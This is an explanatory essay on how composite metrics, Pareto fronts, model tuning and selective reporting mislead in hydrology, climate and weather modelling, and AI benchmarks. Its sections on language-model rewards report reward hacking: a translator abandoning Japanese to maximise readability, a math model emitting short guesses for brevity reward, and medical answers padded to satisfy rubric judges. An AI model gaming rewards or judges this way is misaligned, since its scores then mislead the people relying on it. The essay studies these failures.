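With ten unrelated metrics, being on the Pareto front is almost no evidence that a model is good. Real metrics usually overlap, which keeps the front smaller but also means the extra metrics add less information. Yapo and colleagues report that the Weather Service used as many as ten measures to calibrate the Sacramento model.

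Unless there are ties, an extra metric can only add models to the front. Suppose a fourth model, D, has errors of 2 and 5. Model A dominates it, but D joins the front if someone adds a third metric on which it beats A. A developer who can choose the metrics can therefore put a poor model on the front by adding one on which it does well. A prescribed list of metrics prevents this, but whoever writes the list still influences which models look defensible.

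### When two errors look better than one

One way to choose from a front is to take the model closest to the ideal. Many hydrologists do this with the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²].

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, a is the ratio of their standard deviations, and b is the ratio of their means. A perfect simulation has a value of 1 for all three and a score of 1. This is the alternative score that corrected the overly steady flows in the Austrian basins, so it removes one known fault of squared error, but it is still a composite score.

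Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, showed that a second error can raise a model's score. They compared two simulations of a record with two identical floods. Both simulations make the first flood 25% too small. One gets the second flood exactly right, and the other makes it 20% too large.

| Second flood | r | a | b | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
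| 20% too large | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The simulation with two wrong floods scores much higher because the excess water in the second flood offsets the missing water in the first, bringing the mean close to the observed one. The variability also improves, and only the correlation gets worse, by too little to matter. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency ranks the two simulations correctly because it squares each error before adding them, so errors of opposite sign can't cancel.

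Keeping the three components separate would not have solved this. The first simulation has the better correlation and the second has the better mean and variability, so neither dominates the other and both would be on the Pareto front. If the metrics were the errors in the two floods instead, the first simulation would dominate the second. Which models are on the front depends on how the modeller measures error, and a clearly worse model can be on it when a metric lets errors cancel.

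Cinkus and colleagues repeated the comparison with 361 simulated sizes for each of the two floods, or 130,321 combinations. For every wrong size of the first flood, some wrong size of the second gave a higher Kling–Gupta score than the correct size did. An automatic calibration that cannot correct its error on one flood may therefore choose parameters that make its simulation of another less accurate.

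A 2020 variant, the Liu mean efficiency, is worse. It multiplies the correlation by the ratio of simulated to observed variability and compares the product with 1, so a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 and twice the observed variability gets a perfect score if its mean is right.

The researchers also tested two models of the Unica springs in Slovenia over one year. One was a neural network, and the other represented the aquifer as a set of connected buckets. The network was usually closer to the observed flow, and its total absolute error was about 13% lower. But the bucket model's overestimates of some floods offset its underestimates of others, so its mean flow was almost exactly right. Its Kling–Gupta score, calculated from the published components, is about 0.87, against 0.76 for the network.

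This case is less clear than the two floods. Cinkus and colleagues deliberately chose a bucket simulation with strong cancellation, and they acknowledge that their preference for the network is partly expert judgement. The network's flow also varied only 78% as much as the observed flow, so someone who needed realistic variability could reasonably choose the bucket model.

They recommend scores less prone to cancellation, or more weight on correlation. Multiplying the correlation term by 4 before squaring puts the network ahead, but multiplying it by 3 does not. Anyone who sets this factor after seeing the results can therefore decide which model wins.

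### Composite rewards in language models

Developers of language models also combine several scores, usually as rewards in reinforcement learning. In an early study, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers averaged several other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for human judgement.

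When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the turning point the reward's proxy point, since beyond it a higher reward no longer indicates a better reply. They then fitted the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The fitted score peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points, so how far one reward can safely be increased depends on the level of the other.

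The researchers trained the model to reach the joint proxy point without passing it, while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. The method automatically adjusted the weights on the rewards during training, which gave better results than fixed weights. Targets 10% higher or lower did worse. But the method depends on knowing where the proxy points are, which requires at least occasional access to the true measure of quality. The study also covered only one small model, one dataset and two rewards.

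A reward's weight can also be misleading because it does not show how much influence the reward has. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies this in the GRPO algorithm, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their plain sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the second and only 0.20 with the first. Training therefore follows the second reward almost exclusively, even though both have the same weight.

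The researchers trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they simply added the two rewards, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, in English, scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

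Ichihara and colleagues then divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. Both rewards improved slightly, and the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time. Two other models did better than their untrained versions even when the rewards were added without normalising, but normalising improved them further.

### Brevity against correctness

Equal influence is not enough if one reward is much easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for answers under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both aims are legitimate, and short correct answers exist. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

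| Training reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Equal sum, each reward normalised | 21.7% | 9 |
| Adaptive constraint | 22.2% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

In four of the versions, the model stopped working through the problems and just guessed. Neither normalising nor an adaptation of Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method helped. Such a model can still be on the Pareto front for correctness and brevity, as long as no equally brief model is right more often.

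When brevity and correctness points are added with equal weight, a short guess always earns the brevity point. An attempt that earns only the correctness point, 90% of the time, scores less on average. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that training then ends with the easier behaviour, even if the model starts out favouring the harder one.

A 10% weight on brevity fails even though a correct answer then earns nine times the reward of a short one, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, and four of them are short. The rewards are 0.1 for the short answers and 0 for the others, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After the division, the short answers get +1 and the long ones −1, the same as if brevity had a weight of 50%. Lowering the weight therefore doesn't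 reduce the push towards short answers on problems this hard.

This also makes a safe weight hard to find. In another experiment, a deliberately faulty reward favoured negative answers. When this reward had a 10% weight, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6% of the problems, but a smaller model from the same family solved only 4.0%.

Two more elaborate methods also failed. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the front to guide training, on the grounds that rewards can improve together far from the front but conflict near it. Li and colleagues' version also produced nine-token guesses, though the original was designed for image generators. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training so that a model can't rely on any one. When Li and colleagues tried this with three rewards, the model exploited the two easier ones and correctness fell sharply.

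What worked was to give no credit for brevity unless the answer was correct:

reward = correctness × (1 + brevity) / 2.

A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short answer 1. Training on these scores kept most of the accuracy and shortened the answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. But the method requires one metric that takes priority over all the others, and Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several metrics have equal claim to priority or none does. A weather model, for example, has no obvious metric to put first in the way that correctness comes first for a mathematics problem.

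### Long checklists

Many developers now reward open-ended answers with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this for medical questions. Training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised its score on benchmark criteria of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1. On doctor-written criteria not used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

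After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the right decision about whether to seek urgent care, and it is much easier to produce, so extra advice can make up for a missed decision.

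The researchers then grouped the same criteria without changing their wording, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Changing the weights gave 25.3, and halving the maximum length gave 27.1. The way of combining the criteria therefore caused part of the loss, but grouping recovered only about a third of it. An AI model marked the answers, so these scores are not clinical results.

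Part of the remaining loss may come from what the checklist leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and checked the marking with three stronger AI judges. When a weak judge did the marking in training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%, whereas it stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong judge.

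But even when the model was trained with the strong judge, AI judges preferred it to the untrained model only if they saw the rubric. Those that did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria for whether an answer mentions something, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to faults that the rubrics did not cover. Changing the weights or using a Pareto front cannot penalize a fault that no metric measures.

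## What is a good match to observations worth after a model has been calibrated to them?

Climate modellers adjust their simulators until parts of the simulated climate agree with observations, then judge the simulators by how well they match observations, sometimes the same ones. Hydrologists could at least test the Austrian river models on three later years of flow. But a climate model's main purpose is to predict a response to greenhouse gases that nobody has yet observed, and modellers have only one record of past warming to calibrate or test it against.

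### Why climate models need calibration

A global climate model typically divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells 25 to 300 km wide. Clouds are much smaller, so modellers estimate their average effect in each cell with approximate formulas. These formulas contain parameters whose values are uncertain from theory and observations, such as a factor that scales how fast ice crystals fall. When the crystals fall faster, there are fewer ice clouds, so the simulated planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space.

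These parameters matter because temperature depends on a small difference between two large flows of energy. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre (W/m²) and emits almost as much heat. According to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), the difference is only about 0.5 W/m², and changing a model's energy balance by 1 W/m² typically changes its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 W/m², so a 10% error in this cooling could make a model 1 to 3 degrees too warm or too cold.

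In early models that joined an atmosphere to an ocean, the imbalance was so large that the simulated climate quickly drifted away from the real one. Modellers first dealt with this by artificially adding or removing heat and fresh water, according to a passage from *Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) quoted in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk* (2014). As models improved, these "flux corrections" became less accepted, and most centres now adjust cloud parameters instead.

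Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014. All but one adjusted parameters to get properties such as a balanced energy budget, and 70% rated global energy balance a decisive target.

### One calibration, step by step

Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, describe the procedure at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS). A paper on one of the institute's models, *GISS‐E2.1*, gives some of the values. In outline, the developers did the following:

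1. They adjusted single processes. For example, they increased the mixing of surrounding air into rising storm clouds, which strengthened a slow pulse of tropical rainfall that earlier versions had simulated too weakly.
2. They ran the atmosphere alone under the conditions of 1850 and varied a humidity threshold for cloud formation until incoming and outgoing energy balanced. The threshold rose from 54% to 65.5%.
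3. They set the cooling that aerosols (small airborne particles, many of them from pollution) cause by changing clouds to 1 W/m² in the year 2000.
4. They joined the atmosphere to the ocean, let the two drift to a stable state, and judged whether temperature, rainfall, sea ice and ocean currents were realistic overall.

Some of these aims conflict. Hourdin and colleagues note that improving how a model simulates slow variations in tropical rain often makes its average climate less accurate. The joined model takes so long to settle that GISS can't adjust it to match the global temperature exactly. Other centres choose compromises that suit their users. The developers of an Australian model accepted worse results elsewhere to reduce the errors in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere that affect Australian forecasts.

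The model's balanced energy budget in 1850 is no evidence that its clouds are right, because the developers adjusted the clouds in step 2 to produce that balance. Schmidt and colleagues report that GISS does not tune its models to match past warming or to have a particular sensitivity to carbon dioxide, so the simulated warming since 1850 can still serve as a test. The test is imperfect because the aerosol cooling fixed in step 3 affects the result, and because everyone who builds a climate model already knows roughly how much the world has warmed.

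### Errors that cancel

A model that absorbs and emits 245 W/m² has the same energy balance as one that absorbs and emits 240. Errors cancelled in this way in ICON, a German climate model whose developers had changed it many times without recalibrating it. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery and automatic tuning* reports that the default version could reach a reasonable balance only by overestimating both the energy absorbed and the energy emitted, and that it had too few clouds.

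Cancellation is more serious when it affects predictions. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases, aerosols or other influences make to the energy balance. For a forcing that grows gradually, the warming is approximately

warming = F / (k + f),

where F is the total forcing, k is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and f is the extra heat that the planet loses to space per degree. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m², so its eventual warming, the equilibrium climate sensitivity, is about 3.7 / f. Take two invented models, both with k = 0.7. Model A has f = 1.3 and Model B has f = 0.7.

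| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 2.8 degrees | 5.3 degrees |
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.7 W/m² | 2.7 W/m² |
| Aerosol forcing | −1.0 W/m² | −1.5 W/m² |
| Warming so far | 0.85 degrees | 0.86 degrees |
| Warming when greenhouse forcing reaches 6 W/m², with aerosols unchanged | 2.5 degrees | 3.2 degrees |

We can't tell the two models apart by the total warming so far, because B's stronger aerosol cooling offsets its higher sensitivity. Their warming diverges once greenhouse gases dominate.

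One version of a climate model can match past warming better than another yet be less realistic in how its clouds produce rain. In *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model and their impact on 20th century warming*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy of the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory built two alternative versions of the laboratory's CM3 model. All three versions reached the desired energy balance and had nearly the same present-day climate, but the cooling from aerosols acting on clouds differed by up to 1.2 W/m². The original version warmed too little over the twentieth century. The developers could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but Hourdin and colleagues point out that this size was smaller than observations support.

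Mauritsen and colleagues also compared three plausible calibrations of one model, and found that the choice affected climate sensitivity less than they had expected. But Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* that the sensitivities still differed by more than 0.5 degrees, although the global averages looked equally plausible.

Cancelling errors can also slow improvement. Suppose a model's clouds reflect 3 W/m² too much sunlight and its sea ice reflects 3 W/m² too little. Correcting only the clouds leaves the planet absorbing too much energy, so the better model gets a worse score. Hourdin and colleagues warn that the more strongly a group has tuned a model, the harder it is to show that a better formula for some process is an improvement.

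### How many groups tune to past warming?

Hourdin and colleagues report that modellers disagree about using the warming record. In their survey, 35% rated twentieth-century warming as very important to decisive in developing their models, while 30% would not consider it at all. Gavin Schmidt (2016), in *Tuning in to climate models*, reads the same survey as showing that about half the groups did not tune to changes over time, such as the warming trend, so that they could test against them. The two figures may measure different things, because a group can care about the trend without adjusting parameters to fit it. Only 21% of the centres used twentieth-century simulations to adjust parameters.

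A group can also use the record indirectly, by no longer adjusting a parameter once the warming looks right or by leaving out a new process that would spoil the match. In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with a higher sensitivity tended, like Model B, to have stronger aerosol cooling. This raised the suspicion that groups had balanced one against the other. Schmidt and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since the correlation was only 0.24 in one generation of models and 0.19 in the next.

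Isaac Held told a reporter for Science that "all models have tuned it". Gavin Schmidt objects that models from around 2012 simulated between 0.25 and 1.17 degrees of warming from 1900 to 1999, a range too wide for precise tuning. That rules out close fitting across the whole field, but not looser selection, in which groups rework or abandon only the worst versions.

### The model whose developers lowered its sensitivity

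*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how developers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg openly used the temperature record to tune their model. Colleagues had corrected programming errors in its atmosphere model. The corrections roughly doubled the climate sensitivity, from 3.5 degrees to about 7, because low tropical clouds now disappeared quickly as the simulated climate warmed. The earlier model had already warmed more than the real world did.

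The team didn't want to restore the errors, and at the time had no adjustable aerosol effect that could offset the extra warming. They decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 degrees. Measuring it directly takes a 150-year simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide, plus weeks or months to prepare the ocean. Instead they ran the atmosphere alone twice for about ten years, once with the sea surface 4 degrees warmer, and measured how much extra heat the planet lost per degree. They then estimated

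new sensitivity = old sensitivity × (old heat loss per degree / new heat loss per degree).

The corrected model lost about half as much extra heat per degree of warming as the old one, so its estimated warming doubled from 3.5 to about 7 degrees. The test took one night, so the modelers could repeat it after every change.

A tenfold increase in the mixing between small convective clouds and the surrounding air removed most of the excess. But while the team prepared the full model with its ocean, the sensitivity rose again to nearly 5 degrees. They changed the parameters responsible, but in the next version the sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell over tropical land. The settings that had helped with these two faults also raised the sensitivity. The team reached an acceptable compromise, with a sensitivity of 2.8 degrees, only after finding another control, which affects the low sheets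 of cloud over cool seas.

The finished model matches the record very well. The average of 100 simulations follows the observed long-term warming, and the observed temperature only occasionally falls outside the range of the simulations.

The match shows that a single set of formulas can combine a sensitivity near 3 degrees with realistic warming and an acceptable present-day climate. It doesn't independently confirm that the Earth's sensitivity is near 3 degrees, because the developers chose that value to improve the match. It also doesn't confirm the behaviour of each type of cloud. Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks, so one that is too strong could offset another that is too weak. They describe a reasonable match to the record as necessary but insufficient for a model that projects future warming.

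The timing of the warming is somewhat better evidence, since they had tuned the model to a target sensitivity and not to the shape of the warming curve. They used a simple two-layer climate model to estimate how a version with a sensitivity of 7 degrees would have warmed. With everything else unchanged, it warmed about 0.5 degrees more than observed. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² corrected the total warming, but made the simulated climate too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so one could not offset the other throughout the record. This is evidence against the kind of cancellation in Model B, at least in an extreme form. It does not rule out that the geographical pattern of ocean warming temporarily held back the warming of a very sensitive climate.

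Gavin Schmidt thinks it was probably justified to avoid a sensitivity of 7 degrees, which plenty of other evidence rules out, but not to tune to a specific value within the plausible range. Mauritsen and Roeckner reply that they were trying to match the warming record and adjusted the sensitivity only to do that. Either way, readers can judge the match properly because the two researchers explained how they obtained it. If the team had quietly discarded the 7-degree version, the published model would have looked like independent support for a moderate sensitivity. Fewer published models have high sensitivities than one might expect if development choices varied at random. One possible explanation is that teams discarded high-sensitivity versions, though Mauritsen and Roeckner say nobody can tell how common this practice is.

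### Using evidence once or twice

Some modellers think it would be wasteful not to use the warming record to constrain their models. This is a strong argument when the goal is prediction. Suppose two settings for clouds seem equally plausible, but the observed warming is four times as likely under the first as under the second. The record then makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the first, and a forecaster who ignored it would have to treat the two as equally good.

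A developer who chooses the first setting because of the record, and then treats the model's match to the record as new support, counts the same evidence twice. The odds seem to rise from 4:1 to 16:1, although nobody has learned anything new. A tuned model may well be the best available predictor, but its fit to the tuning data will overstate how reliable its predictions are.

How much tuning helps prediction also depends on what modellers tune. Gavin Schmidt suggests that matching the average climate is worthwhile for predicting Arctic sea ice, because the future of the ice depends strongly on how much there is at the start. He also distinguishes choosing the best value of an uncertain parameter within reasonable bounds from inserting artificial flows of heat to hide a bias. If a model matches observations only when a parameter leaves its plausible range, as with the cloud droplets in CM3,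 the match is a reason to suspect the model's formulas.

A model can also fit observations too closely. Hourdin and colleagues estimate that natural variability alone can change a century's warming by about 0.1 degrees in either direction. The real climate followed only one of the possible paths, so a developer who tunes the simulated warming to within less than 0.1 degrees of the observed value is fitting chance. Researchers have also corrected several older records, including early twentieth-century temperatures and ocean heat content before 1990, so a model tuned closely to the uncorrected data would have matched measurement errors.

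### Ruling out bad settings

History matching is a calibration method that looks for models consistent with the observations rather than for the best fit. Williamson, Blaker and Sinha (2017), in *Tuning without over-tuning*, explain the idea with the Atlantic overturning circulation, whose observed flow is about 17.5 million cubic metres of water per second, with a standard error of 1.5 million. A model that gives 15 million is consistent with the observations, so there is no reason to tune it closer to 17.5 million. A value of 22 million would be too far away.

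The method tries to rule out parameter settings that are clearly too far from the observations. For one metric and a set of parameter values x, the implausibility is

I(x) = |z − m(x)| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃).

Here z is the observed value and m(x) is a prediction of the simulator's output at parameter setting x. The prediction comes from an emulator, a fast statistical model that researchers train on a few hundred runs of the full simulator because they can't run it millions of times. V₁ is the variance of the observational error, V₂ is the variance that modellers allow for simulator faults that no parameter setting can fix, and V₃ is the uncertainty of m(x). Researchers rule out x if I(x) is above 3, because for any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean.

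For example, the average temperature of the world's oceans at a depth of 5 metres is 18.15 degrees, with a standard error of 0.051. Williamson and colleagues allowed an equal error for faults in the simulator, which makes the combined standard error 0.072. If the emulator predicts 18.40 degrees for a setting and its prediction has no uncertainty, the implausibility is 0.25 / 0.072 = 3.5, which is too high. If the emulator's own standard error is 0.1 degrees, the implausibility falls to 2.0 and the setting is not ruled out yet. A low implausibility can therefore mean either that the setting is good or that nobody has tried anything like it yet. An optimiser might choose such a setting as the best, whereas history matching keeps it for further testing.

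Williamson and colleagues applied the method to NEMO, an ocean model that many climate models include. They varied about 20 parameters in three rounds of 400 simulations, each simulation covering 150 years, and trained new emulators after each round.

| Round | Metrics | Settings ruled out if they failed | Share of original settings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | temperature at 8 depths | 3 or more metrics | 22.5% |
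| 2 | temperature at 10 depths, salinity at 5 | 3 or more metrics | 4% |
| 3 | the same | 2 or more metrics | 1.5% |

NEMO's standard settings passed the first round but not the second. At some depths, the temperature and salinity they produced were more than ten standard deviations from the observations.

The first round selected simulations by temperature alone, yet the remaining simulations also had much more realistic salinity. The salinity improvement is better evidence than the temperature match because salinity wasn't used in the selection. Temperature and salinity aren't independent, since both depend on how the ocean mixes, but the improvement suggests that the temperature test removed settings with the wrong mixing.

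History matching still depends on judgement. The researchers had to estimate the observational errors because the dataset didn't include suitable ones, and they had no firm basis for the size of V₂. The method rules out good settings if V₂ is too small and almost nothing if it is too large. The deep ocean also takes thousands of years to settle, so a simulation might match the observations after 150 years and then drift away from them. The method doesn't remove the problem of double use either, since every remaining setting will agree reasonably well with the data used to rule out the others.

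Its main advantage is that it leaves a range of settings whose predictions can be compared. The hydrologists Beven and Binley had a similar aim when they kept every parameter set that scored above a chosen threshold, but here the cut-off depends on stated errors. If no setting survives and the stated errors are right, the fault is in the simulator's formulas, and tuning cannot fix it.

Researchers can also apply the method to a single process. *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* describes a project that looked for settings that make the low clouds in two French climate models agree with much more detailed simulations. The observed global climate can then still be used for testing. But Hourdin and colleagues expect some global adjustment to remain necessary for a while, because the energy balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a W/m². Modellers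 often save computing time by not recalculating radiation at every step, and that alone can cause an error of several W/m².

### Calibrated ensembles and disclosure

Machine learning has made it easier to find many acceptable versions of a climate model. Hassler and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elsaesser and colleagues, who ran a climate model with many parameter settings and trained a neural network to emulate the results. They used the emulator to find settings that matched a set of observations, which gave them a second, "calibrated" ensemble. An ensemble like this can show how much a model's predictions depend on the particular settings its developers chose, which a single tuned version can't. In a 2024 study by Duffy and colleagues, which also used a single climate model, the response of clouds to warming varied widely with the parameter settings.

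Automatic calibration still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the observations, the acceptable errors and the parameters to vary. All versions also share the same formulas, so if those are wrong, the ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. That is one reason Hourdin and colleagues want research groups to keep developing different models. They warn that if every group tuned to the same metrics, the models would agree more closely, but their results would be no more certain.

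Hassler and colleagues argue that benchmarking should help people choose a model for a particular purpose rather than rank models from best to worst. A model's rank can change with the metric and even with the observations used for comparison. They recommend combining many metrics with checks on individual processes, and regularly adding new observations to detect overfitting. They also consider it a useful test to compare the projections older models made decades ago with what has happened since.

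Readers also need to know which observations the developers used for tuning. When analysts combine projections, they sometimes give more weight to models with better scores. Schmidt and colleagues point out that if some groups tuned to the metric that sets the weights and others didn't, the weighting will favour the groups that tuned, whether or not their models predict better. Yet the international comparison of climate models that preceded the survey did not require groups to document their tuning.

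Hourdin and colleagues proposed that every group publish its tuning targets, state whether it used the twentieth-century trend, and report any parameter it had to push to its limits. They also suggested that groups publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning.

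## What does a full report of every metric reveal?

Readers who know which observations a developer tuned to can discount the scores that depend on them. A simpler requirement is full reporting, under which developers must report every score on a prescribed list for every model they submit. In the best case, readers can then work out exactly how much of a better score came from gaming.

### Recovering the correlation

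Take the damped temperature forecast, which gained a lower squared error without any new information. For unbiased forecasts of a quantity with variance 1, the mean squared error is 1 + s² − 2rs, where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts and r is their correlation with the observations. A reader who has both the error and s can solve for r:

r = (1 + s² − error) / (2s).

| Forecast | Mean squared error | s | Recovered r |
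|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Same forecast, damped | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Better informed, full strength | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 |

The damped forecast ties with the better-informed one when they are compared on error alone. When the table also includes s, the damped forecast's apparent gain disappears and the better-informed forecast's gain remains.

Even a developer who knows the rule in advance can't get around it by damping. Multiplying every predicted departure by another positive factor changes both the error and s, and the formula still gives 0.60. Frequency bias lacked this protection, because a developer could bring it to 1 without predicting wet days on the right dates.

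This works only if the developer computes both metrics on the same output and the metrics together determine the quality the reader cares about. Bias alone violates the second condition. If every full-strength forecast is 0.3 too warm, the mean squared error rises by 0.09 to 0.89, and the formula gives an r of about 0.56, although the true value is still 0.60. Adding a column for the average error fixes this, because the reader can subtract its square from the mean squared error before applying the formula.

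Wind forecasts need a column for wind speed as well as for the east–west and north–south parts that models usually predict. In its WeatherBench 2 paper, Google Research found that GraphCast's wind speeds were too low on average, and increasingly so at longer lead times. Neither part showed this bias, so a table with only the two parts would not have revealed it. Averaging can produce such a fault. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the best forecast of the east–west part is zero, which is unbiased but implies calm air on a day that is certain to be windy.

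### One output for every metric

Suppose a developer has a large, perfectly reliable ensemble whose members each have a correlation of 0.6 with the weather. Each member has an error of 0.80, and the ensemble mean has an error of 0.40. The rule requires the developer to report both error and activity but doesn't specify which output to use.

| Output used for error | Output used for activity | Error | s | Recovered r |
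|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single member | Single member | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble mean | Ensemble mean | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble mean | Single member | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |

The last row combines the accuracy of the average with the activity of a single member. Both numbers are correct and the developer has left nothing out, but no forecast has a correlation of 0.80. WeatherBench 2 avoids this mixing by listing the European Centre's ensemble mean as a separate entry.

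*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the score tables that four companies published with new language models in one week of September 2026. The tables mixed results from the companies' own test runs with numbers from public leaderboards and rivals' announcements. On the AutomationBench test, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. The two results for Opus 5 differ by 23 points, more than three times its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in either table.

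Marie attributes such differences to the test conditions. In tests of AI agents, the score also depends on the software around the model, which sets its instructions, tools, time limits and number of retries. Marie accepts reusing a published score if the conditions were the same. But a new model may get the latest software and a careful search for the best settings, while its rivals' scores come from older or cheaper runs. A full-reporting rule therefore has to prescribe the test conditions as well as the metrics.

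### How much can a developer gain by leaving results out?

A complete table also prevents the developer from choosing which results to show. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much that choice can improve a method's ranking. They ranked 13 forecasting methods by a percentage error on 13 standard datasets, covering subjects such as tourism and road traffic. For each method, they then looked for the selection of datasets that made it look best.

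With three datasets, a common number in published studies, 54% of the methods could rank first and 92% could rank in the top three, depending on which of the 13 datasets were chosen. With four datasets, which can be chosen in 715 ways, the figures were 46% and 77%. With six, 77% of the methods could still rank in the top three. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a suitable choice of six made it the best method overall. Reporting all 13 datasets removes the option of selecting favorable ones.

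These figures show what someone determined to cherry-pick could achieve, not what researchers usually do. But choices made in good faith can also mislead. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three reduces by about 40% the risk of naming the wrong method as best.

The complete results do not show a clear winner either. A neural network called NHITS and a classical method called ETS shared the best median rank, but NHITS fell as low as tenth on some datasets, while ETS was steadier apart from one twelfth place. ETS is therefore probably the safer choice for someone who needs a dependable method, and a table of four chosen datasets could easily hide that.

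*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) uses a deliberately bad method to show how selective reporting can mislead. The archive is a public collection of datasets for testing programs that classify time series, such as sensor recordings. Its curators altered a standard method of comparing two series by discarding the first quarter of each. The altered method beat the standard one on all twenty datasets they chose to report, but it was clearly not an improvement on the whole archive. Some published papers report only part of the archive, such as 48 of 85 datasets, without giving a reason, so readers can't tell whether the authors chose those datasets because the results were favorable.

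### Ten of the last three floods

Omitting one kind of error, such as false alarms, can be as misleading as omitting a dataset. Aitken and colleagues imagined a flood model that had predicted ten floods when only three occurred. The group behind it advertised only the three correct predictions. An agency that trusted the advertisement prepared a major response to the next warning, and no flood came.

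Suppose the model issued a forecast every week for five years, and three of its ten warnings were right. The full table would be:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Flood forecast | 3 | 7 |
| No flood forecast | 0 | 250 |

The group advertised only the first column, in which the model is perfect. Peirce's measure, the share of floods caught minus the share of quiet weeks with a false warning, is also excellent at 1 − 7/257, or 0.97, because quiet weeks are common. But 70% of the warnings were false. If preparing for a flood costs the same each time, the agency saves money by acting on the warnings only if preparing costs less than 30% of the damage it prevents. Anyone with all four counts can repeat this calculation with their own costs.

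The counts also have to come from forecasts issued at regular intervals. A group that tests its model only in the week before each known flood will never record a false alarm, so Aitken and colleagues ask developers to score every forecast from a defined period of operation.

### Existing rules and proposals

WeatherBench 2 applies the same metrics to all its models, mostly over the same year and on the same grid, and its scoring code is public. The headline scores for single forecasts cover eight quantities, including temperature, wind and pressure. Seven use RMSE, and the eighth, rainfall, uses SEEPS, which sorts each forecast and observation into dry, light or heavy rain and was designed to discourage smooth forecasts.

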